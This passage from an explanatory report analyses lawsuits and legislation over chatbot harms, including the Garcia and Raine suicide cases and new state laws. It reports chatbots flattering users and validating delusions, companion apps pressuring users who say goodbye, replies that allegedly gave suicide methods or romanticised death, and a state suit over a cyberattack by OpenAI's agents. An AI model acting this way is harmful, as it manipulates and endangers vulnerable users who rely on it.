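Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. The lawyers in *Lyons* argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to validate a user's paranoid delusions. But in 1994 the California Supreme Court limited this test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that a language model is too complex for that. As people come to expect flattery, it also becomes harder to argue that a flattering chatbot is less safe than they expected, and many people in the Elon survey had already noticed their chatbot agreeing too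 much.

Under the risk-benefit test, the claimant first shows that the design caused the injury. The company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. In many other states, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

The table shows how the risk-benefit test applies to a companion app that responds to a user's goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. The evidence comes from the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

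| What jurors weigh | Evidence about the hint |
|---|---|
| **Seriousness of the possible harm** | Probably minor for most people, such as a later bedtime, but perhaps worse for someone already in distress |
| **Likelihood of harm** | People stayed 82 seconds longer on average than after a neutral farewell. Nobody measured injuries. |
| **Feasibility of a safer design** | High. One of the six apps tested never put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye. |
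| **Cost of a safer design** | Probably low, apart from the usage the company would lose |
| **What users would lose** | Very little, because the hint did not increase their enjoyment |

A company would struggle to defend the hint on these facts, because the company gets almost all of the benefit. But the claimant would first have to connect the hint to an injury. Even if it added 82 seconds every night for nine weeks, the total would be about 86 minutes. Features like this may therefore be among the hardest to win damages for, even though they are the easiest to condemn. A warm manner could plausibly influence someone's life more, but many users value it, so the company would have real benefits to show the jury.

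National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises a different difficulty with alternative designs. Nobody programs a language model's individual replies, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that developers cannot say precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. It may be hard, then, to identify what the developer should have built differently. However, a claimant can compare whole versions of a product without explaining every word. OpenAI replaced its flattering GPT-4o update with an earlier version within days, so it had an alternative, although that version may not have been safe either.

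### Why families sue over design instead of words

In many of these cases, the most disturbing evidence is what the chatbot wrote, but the families' lawyers focus on how the company designed it, largely because of two legal protections for speech and online content.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including a court's power to award damages for it. The amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. If a family argues that a company should pay because its chatbot expressed a harmful idea, the company can reply that the idea was protected. This defence is weaker against a claim that the company should have checked a user's age or ended a dangerous session.

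Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of material someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. A chatbot company has a weaker defense under this law because its own model writes the replies. It could still argue that the replies draw on users' messages or on text that other people wrote. That argument is harder to make when the claim is about the chatbot's memory or session length.

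Claims about a chatbot's words can also fail on ordinary legal grounds. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by a radio host over a false statement ChatGPT had made about him (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). Defamation has its own requirements, so the ruling is weak evidence of whether a family could sue over a reply that encouraged suicide.

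Strict product liability applies only to products, so a claim of this kind over ChatGPT's design depends on whether the court considers ChatGPT a product. OpenAI describes it in court filings as "a software-based service". Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review cites a 2023 California ruling that treated Facebook as closer to a service, and a federal ruling from the same year that examined each feature separately to see whether it resembled a product. If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

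### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The best-known ruling on these questions came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that his relationship with the app's characters led to his death.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including strict liability and negligence, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy, so Conway made no finding about what had happened to Setzer.

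Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design features, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she left the company free to raise the issue again with more evidence. The title of one commentary, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, therefore goes further than the ruling.

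Conway also left open whether the design was defective and whether it caused the death. She did not rule on Section 230 because the company had not relied on it in its motion. In July she refused to let the company appeal early. Because she sits on a federal trial court in Florida, judges in California can follow her reasoning but don't have to. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will hear the case and no appeals court will review her decisions.

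### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

A California procedure called coordination lets one judge manage similar lawsuits from different counties. Each family keeps its own case, but the judge can settle shared questions once, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request and that the father in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best known of the cases, opposed it.

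Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their allegations cover all three layers. The table compares the allegations with OpenAI's main answers, filed in November 2025.

| Layer | What the Raine family alleges | How OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Output** | ChatGPT gave their son information about methods of suicide and offered to help him write a note. | He broke the terms of use, which forbid getting around the safeguards. |
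| **Crisis response** | OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but the product never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. | ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. |
| **Design and incentives** | Memory, a human-like manner and constant agreement made him depend on ChatGPT instead of his family. OpenAI also rushed its safety testing. | ChatGPT did not cause his death, and he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. |

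If the family is right about the flags, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger. The 100 referrals could help either side, because a jury might take them as evidence that the company kept trying to help, or that its product repeatedly detected the danger and kept responding in a way that wasn't working.

The terms-of-use argument is legally weaker than it may sound, because California expects manufacturers to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI knew that users sometimes disguise dangerous questions as fiction. But jurors can reduce damages according to the user's share of the fault, so the argument could still cost the family money.

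The lawyers who requested coordination based their case on the chatbot's features, alleging that OpenAI encouraged dependence through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, constant availability and attempts to prolong conversations. Researchers have barely tested memory or constant availability, so OpenAI's internal test results could matter more to those claims than any published study.

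The number of cases has grown quickly. In July 2026 there were about two dozen, and the families' lawyers told the court they expected at least 50, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Microsoft is now also a defendant. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who had taken over the proceeding, appointed the lawyers who will lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

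By December there were 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father spoke about him in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and kept talking after he asked whether he should kill himself. Many earlier cases concern GPT-4o, but Habib's conversations took place after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and retrained its models, so his case could test the newer safeguards as well as the older design.

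### State lawsuits over what OpenAI said about safety

State governments have sued OpenAI too, mostly under consumer protection laws. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman nine days later, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued in November, but over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, according to the Los Angeles Times.

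The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite statements made to parents, the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also cite replies that allegedly encouraged suicide or delusions. They present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement.

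These suits add the company's public statements as a fourth place where accountability could sit. A state generally has to show that a statement was likely to mislead people, but not that it caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. These suits also make specific promises riskier for companies than vague ones. A court may treat "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary advertising, but anyone can test a promise to alert parents when a teenager is in danger. When the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers tested this with new accounts, no alerts arrived.

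Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The article adds that all of the allegations may predate the teen version of ChatGPT, which came out in August. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous. Even if the product has improved, OpenAI's earlier statements could still have been misleading when it made them.

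Deception is a limited basis for accountability. A company that openly described a harmful design might not have deceived anyone, and one that said little about safety would give a state fewer statements to challenge. Penalties usually go to the state, so a bereaved family may receive nothing even if the state wins.

### What the social media cases tested

Families suing social media companies had already blamed design features such as endless scrolling and notifications, not the posts that young people saw. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the judge in California's coordinated cases, decided that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but she allowed negligence claims. In November 2025 she again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three cases to bellwether trials, test trials that help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth (Atkins,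 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

The first of these trials ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The Los Angeles verdict supports the argument that families can win claims about design even if a court refuses to call the platform a product. The New Mexico case was closer to the states' October suits against OpenAI, because it concerned what Meta had told the public about safety.

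In August, Meta ended another trial by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. It also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The size of the settlement shows that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but the settlement doesn't establish that the features were defective or set a legal rule for chatbots.

Chatbot cases differ from these in ways that help both sides. Section 230 should help OpenAI less than it helped Meta, because ChatGPT's replies don't come from other users. A family may also have a complete transcript of the chatbot's replies to the person who died.

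The First Amendment could be a bigger obstacle, though. A jury has to read a chatbot's replies to assess sycophancy, whereas it can assess endless scrolling without reading any posts. A company could therefore argue that a claim about excessive agreement is really a complaint about the opinions its chatbot expressed. Families could answer that they object to training that rewarded agreement, whatever the opinion was. Claims about session limits or a failure to alert someone avoid most of this dispute, but they may leave out the feature that did the most harm.

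### Proving what caused a suicide

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. There are exceptions, such as in California, where a defendant can be liable for negligence that caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to end their life. More generally, California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, so it doesn't have to be the only cause.

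A crisis-response claim also raises the question of whether the defendant had any duty to act. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering support.

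OpenAI could make the same argument about chatbots. But the pastors counselled people for free as part of their religious work, while OpenAI sells a product, detects danger automatically and has built its own system for responding. A court could also find that the product made the danger worse, which would weaken the comparison with a helper who simply failed to do more.

A company can more easily dispute foreseeability when the user hides a plan. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be much less convincing if a user had repeatedly said they wanted to die.

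Statistics can rarely show what caused one death. If a feature raised serious harm from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000 users, as in the earlier trial example, the chance that it caused any one case would be about 17%. A civil claimant usually has to show that the feature more likely than not caused the harm, so a family relying on statistics alone would have to show that it more than doubled the risk. Most families will have to rely on the transcript, the timing, and testimony from doctors and people who knew the user.

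That evidence exposes the rest of the person's life to examination. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported that lawyers argued over whether jurors in the next round of social media trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A family suing OpenAI can expect similar questions about earlier depression, medication and arguments at home. Some of these questions are fair, because a company shouldn't pay for a death it did not help to cause. But people who were already vulnerable are also the most likely to need a safe product, and earlier depression doesn't rule out the chatbot as a substantial factor in the death.

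### Settlements and a bankrupt company

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and several other lawsuits over harm to teenagers, without disclosing the terms. A settlement gives a family money without years of litigation or the risk of losing at trial. But the public learns less about what the company knew, and other families get no ruling to rely on.

On October 12, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, a US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. This created a new problem for families who had not yet been paid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the filing doesn't show that they alone caused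 it.

A company's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. People with claims for injury or death generally become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after lenders with collateral and certain other creditors have been paid. Character.AI owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Character.AI held an auction in December. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had bid more than $32 million for its app, models and other assets. Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology. The two sales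 would therefore bring in less than $45 million in cash, which would not cover the company's debts even before bankruptcy costs.

If $30 million remained for unsecured creditors with claims totaling $100 million, each would receive 30 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would get $1.5 million, though insurance could increase that amount.

The families may not be able to sue the new owner either. Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not be responsible for harm before the sale. It could keep running the same app, with the same models and many of the same characters, while people harmed under the old owner divide what is left of the purchase price.

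The court was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8. Forty-two state attorneys general had opposed the sale over the privacy of children's chats, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The company says the buyer will not receive any accounts of users under 18. But the children's chats may be the best evidence in any remaining lawsuit, so deleting them to protect privacy could destroy a family's case unless someone preserves the relevant records first.

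Other defendants may still be able to pay. Conway allowed claims against Google to continue in *Garcia*, on the theory that the company had supplied part of the technology and helped Character.AI. A family that has not settled could make similar claims but would have to prove Google's own part in the harm.

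## What legislation requires at each layer

While these lawsuits continue, legislatures have begun writing rules specifically for chatbots. New York passed the first state law on chatbots as part of its 2025 budget, California followed that October, and several states then modelled bills on California's, according to JCOTS.

The table lists, by layer, the main duties in five state laws, two EU laws and a Chinese draft. Notices that a chatbot is not human appear under outputs, and break reminders appear under design.

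| Law | Who is covered | Duty on outputs | Duty in a crisis | Duty on design or incentives | Who enforces it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York**, companion law | AI companions, for users of any age | Notice at the start and every three hours | Reasonable efforts to detect danger, and a referral | None | Attorney general | November 5, 2025 |
| **California**, SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet social needs | Notice if users could mistake it for a person; limits on sexual content for known minors | Protocol with a referral; yearly reports from July 2027 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Injured people, by suing | January 1, 2026 |
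| **California**, SB 1119 | The same chatbots, if they admit under-18s | No romance, undue flattery or claims to have emotions | Referral, plus a parent alert or direct helpline access if danger is imminent | Memory and notifications off, time limits, advertising limits | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | January 1, 2027; most duties from July 1 |
| **Washington**, HB 2225 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | Notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | Detection and referral; published yearly count | Reasonable measures against manipulative techniques, for minors | Attorney general and injured people | January 1, 2027 |
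| **Oregon**, SB 1546 | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Notice if users could mistake it for a person; no claims of sentience to minors | Detection, referral and further help; published yearly count | No rewards meant to maximise time and no guilt at goodbye, for minors | Injured people, by suing | January 1, 2027 |
| **EU**, AI Act | AI systems used in the EU | Notice, unless it is obvious | None specific to chatbots | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | National authorities | Ban from February 2, 2025; notice from August 2, 2026 |
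| **EU**, Product Liability Directive | Products, including software | Compensation for harm from a defect | The same | The same | Injured people, by suing | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| **China**, draft rules | Services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction | No encouragement of suicide or self-harm | A person takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | No design goal of causing dependence; reminder after two hours | Internet regulator and other authorities | Draft of December 2025 |

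### Crisis protocols in New York and California

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Its main provision, on the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) page, forbids companies to offer an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The Rockland County Business Journal reports that users must also see a notice at the start of each session and every three hours.

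The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. JCOTS reports concerns that these exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots from the law, but a chatbot that also talks with a user about a personal quarrel is not used only for productivity.

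An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users of any age without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. The law sets no standard of accuracy, so a company can meet this requirement whether its detector misses four in ten people at risk or one in twenty.

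From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many referrals they issued and how their protocols work. They must measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", and the office will publish data from the reports. A referral count is hard to interpret by itself. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, the higher threshold would cut referrals from about 11,400 a week to about 1,900, but readers could not tell from the count that the detector also missed eight times as many people at risk.

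Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so if a chatbot failed to refer someone on ten occasions, the minimum award might be $1,000 or $10,000. The minimum matters most for people with modest injuries, because a family's actual damages after a death would usually be far higher.

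An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law includes neither provision. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after legislators made substantial changes at the industry's request.

### Adam's Law

California returned to design a year later, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. It keeps the first law's definition of a companion chatbot. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) write that this definition is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

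The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults that only a parent can change. These defaults turn off push notifications and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. They also turn off memory of past conversations, with more flexibility from age 16. Information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as memory, so a company could still keep notes on earlier signs of danger. The provision on time limits makes no exception for a teenager who is talking about suicide when the hour runs out.

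Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or using flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". They may not sell personal information from the chat or use it to target advertising at the child. This limits what companies can earn from what a child confides, but they can still show ads based on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session.

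In a crisis, the chatbot must refer the child to a suitable service. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators must alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm, but the statute is less strict. Its duty arises only when it judges a threat to be credible and imminent, and it can then choose between alerting a linked parent and offering the child direct access to a helpline. An operator will therefore seldom have this duty if its system classifies few threats this way.

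If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. A rule like this would protect the kind of evidence that could be lost in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

SB 1119 removes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1. During those six months, California might not require even a break reminder for a 13-year-old.

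### Manipulative techniques in Washington and Oregon

Washington and Oregon passed their laws in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026), Washington's law is the most prescriptive of the three and California's SB 243 is the most limited.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against eight "manipulative engagement techniques", but only if they know the user is a minor or have aimed the chatbot at minors. The techniques include prompting a minor to return for emotional support, giving excessive praise to prolong use, promoting isolation from family or friends, and acting lonely or distressed when the user wants to leave. The first draft of the bill required operators to prohibit these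 techniques outright. The final wording is fairer to a company whose model occasionally breaks a rule it was trained to follow, but it also gives that company more room to argue that its efforts were good enough.

A violation of Washington's AI companion chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. According to Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, injured people can sue for actual damages, which a court can increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap.

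Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also protects minors from chatbots that respond to a goodbye by simulating distress or trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. This wording probably doesn't cover the tactic that worked best in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say, because the hint relies on curiosity instead of guilt. Washington's list might cover the hint as a statement meant to discourage breaks.

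Oregon's definition of a companion is also narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, sustaining a personal dialogue and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. A company could therefore try to avoid the law by removing those questions. That might benefit users, but the company would also avoid the duty to have a crisis protocol.

That protocol goes further than California's by requiring the operator to have used clinical expertise to decide what the chatbot does if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Repeating the hotline number indefinitely would be hard to defend under this rule.

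Ruth is an adult, so the limits on manipulation in both states would not protect her. In Washington, she would see a notice each night that she was talking to a machine, and she would get a referral in week 9. JCOTS recommends that every user get a break reminder every two hours, an easy exit, and a default model with limited sycophancy, though adults could choose a different model.

### Why crisis and disclosure duties are more common

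JCOTS found that most state proposals would require a crisis protocol and regular notices that the chatbot is not human. Both requirements are relatively easy to write, and an inspector can easily check whether a notice or a referral appears. A ban on excessive praise is harder to enforce because the inspector has to decide how much praise a poem or a painful confession deserves.

*Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made this objection before the bill passed. It argued that requirements should be objective, testable and based on concrete product features. JCOTS adds that states often lack a technical agency to clarify vague terms, and that attorneys general have few staff to spare for enforcement.

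Difficulty of definition is only part of the explanation. California dropped its ban on addictive rewards in 2025, but Oregon enacted a similar one for minors in 2026. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet had opposed California's bill. A December 2025 executive order also gave states a reason to concentrate on children, because it discouraged them from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety protections. Ten of the sixteen state laws that JCOTS counted contain specific provisions for minors.

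### Telling users what they already know

Disclosure helps users who mistake the chatbot for a human. But a label at the top of the screen may not outweigh hundreds of messages in which the chatbot presents itself as sentient, like those in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. Washington's law addresses this more directly by also requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or contradicting the disclosure.

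Many users aren't mistaken. If the people in Vecchione and colleagues' study already recognised their reliance, they would have learned nothing new from a notice. Nor would a notice have given them someone else to talk to at midnight.

Break reminders also fail to reach most people. A teenager who talked to a chatbot for two hours and 50 minutes every night for nine weeks would spend almost 180 hours with it without reaching the three-hour reminder in SB 243 or Oregon's law. In the diaries that Vecchione and colleagues collected, only the longest sessions would have triggered one.

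A more useful notice might tell users something they cannot easily find out, such as how many hours they spent with the chatbot this month compared with last. JCOTS proposes usage summaries after each session. Their effect on behaviour is uncertain, but a company could test them on a random group of users within weeks.

### Design goals in China, harmful effects in the EU

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI interaction services that directly address a product's purpose. Under the draft, which may have changed since, providers may not design services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. They must also let users leave easily and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

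The draft imposes the strongest crisis duty in the table. If a user explicitly talks of suicide, a human must take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A service with as many users as ChatGPT would need a very large staff to do this. Providers must also assess users' emotions and dependence and intervene when necessary. They would have to monitor intimate conversations closely, and even willing providers would find dependence hard to measure.

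The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that meet three further conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

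Because an effect is enough, a regulator doesn't always need evidence of the company's intent. But the requirement of significant harm raises the problem of causation again. A hint that briefly delays a user's goodbye would probably not qualify, even if a company used it on millions of people. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That list doesn't include loneliness or grief, though some lonely people would qualify for other reasons.

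The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, but doesn't tell them how to design those products. It expressly includes software, while the California cases still leave open whether software counts as a product. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, which would help a family that cannot see how a model was trained. The new rules don't apply to products placed on the market before December 9, 2026.

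### Defining a forbidden design goal

A legislature that wants to ban "addictive design" has to say what a company must stop doing. One approach is to ban features used for a particular purpose. Oregon, for example, bans giving minors rewards or affirmations to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend with the chatbot. But a company can describe almost any feature as helpful, so the regulator needs the company's internal records to establish the purpose.

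A tighter rule could refer to those records. For example, it could forbid operators from using session length, message counts or return rates as a reward signal in training, or as a reason to release one model version over another. An inspector could check compliance by reading the list of reward signals and the notes from each release decision. Meta would have broken such a rule with its AI characters, which it trained and assessed for engagement.

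The rule would have been less effective against the GPT-4o update. The thumbs-up signal measured approval rather than use, so OpenAI could still have trained on it. The release might have broken the rule if, as employees said, OpenAI chose that version partly because more users returned to it each day. Banning approval signals as well would deprive companies of a useful way to find bad answers. A legislature could instead allow them if the company tests for sycophancy before each release and records its reasons for releasing a model despite any warning.

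Another approach is to ban particular features, as California does with its defaults for children. Anyone can check whether notifications are off. But a company can replace a banned feature with another that has the same effect, and legislators may ban features such as memory and notifications without good evidence that they do harm.

A legislature could also limit a measured effect, for example by barring replies to a goodbye that extend the conversation by more than ten seconds, on average, compared with a neutral farewell. All five of the pressuring replies in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, including the hint, would have exceeded that limit, regardless of wording. Such a rule would need an exception for crises, when there may be good reason to keep someone talking. It would also need a standard test, because companies could otherwise choose test conditions that favored their replies.

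### The free-speech challenge

In the United States, each of these rules could face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are most sceptical of laws that single out speech because of its content, and the state must usually show that such a law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A ban on excessive praise is vulnerable because someone has to read the reply to decide whether it is illegal. A one-hour limit applies regardless of topic, so a court might judge it more leniently, although it still restricts how much a user can say and hear.

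A ban on a reward signal regulates speech less directly because it governs how a company trains a product. The company could reply that training is how it decides what its chatbot will express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression, but it did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. A model trained to maximise return visits resembles those feeds more than a model trained to follow a written set of values does.

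Protecting children strengthens a state's case but doesn't guarantee success. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. The evidence on chatbots has similar weaknesses. To regulate what chatbots say to adults, a state would also have to overcome their right to receive speech they want, including flattery.

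The federal government may bring some of these challenges itself. According to Nelson Mullins, the December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws on First Amendment and other grounds. California's new law has an unusual advantage because OpenAI supported it. The lawyer Kandi Parsons explains in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) that companies generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. Parsons expects that some groups would challenge more restrictive laws.

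### Federal bills and the proposal for a duty of care

Congress has not passed a law on chatbot safety for children. When JCOTS reviewed the main bills in August 2026, only the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act had passed the House. It would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors as non-human, offer them crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. The GUARD Act would prohibit minors from using AI companions. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of chatbots' effects on minors' mental health and block states from passing laws on the same matters.

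Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They add that it is unclear what form action on AI will take, and that states may move faster.

*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for a federal duty of care towards minors. Chatbot companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm when they design, develop and operate their products. They would also have to test for risks to minors and publish the results. The Kids Online Safety Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, proposed a similar duty for social media and other online platforms.

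The group mainly argues that companies can abandon voluntary safeguards when these conflict with growth. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also points out that teenagers may move to chatbots with weaker protections, which a law could prevent by holding every company to the same minimum. A duty of care can also cover a harmful feature that no legislator thought to list, such as the goodbye hint.

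Americans for Responsible Innovation also suggests that a law like this would probably have led OpenAI to catch the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch, but this is less certain because the model had already done well in OpenAI's own test of conversations with under-18s about self-harm. A duty to test would have helped only if the law, or an independent body, had required a test closer to the one the Youth AI Safety Institute ran.

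Summaries of California's SB 1119 collected by CalMatters (2026) show that an earlier draft would have given operators a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors. The final summary contains no such duty. The earlier draft would also have sent every audit report to the attorney general. Now the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

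A list of specific duties tells companies more clearly what to do than a general duty does, but it will become outdated sooner. A legislature could combine the two by imposing a general duty and listing some practices that always breach it. Companies would know the minimum, and a regulator could still act against a new tactic if the evidence showed it was dangerous.

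## How liability changes what companies build

A duty of care influences a company mainly through what it expects to pay for breaching that duty. Some critics think this pressure will make chatbots more dangerous. Jess Miers, an assistant professor at the University of Akron School of Law, and Ray Yeh, a first-year law student there, make this case in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an opinion piece for the AI publication Transformer. They argue that companies will protect themselves at the expense of distressed users.

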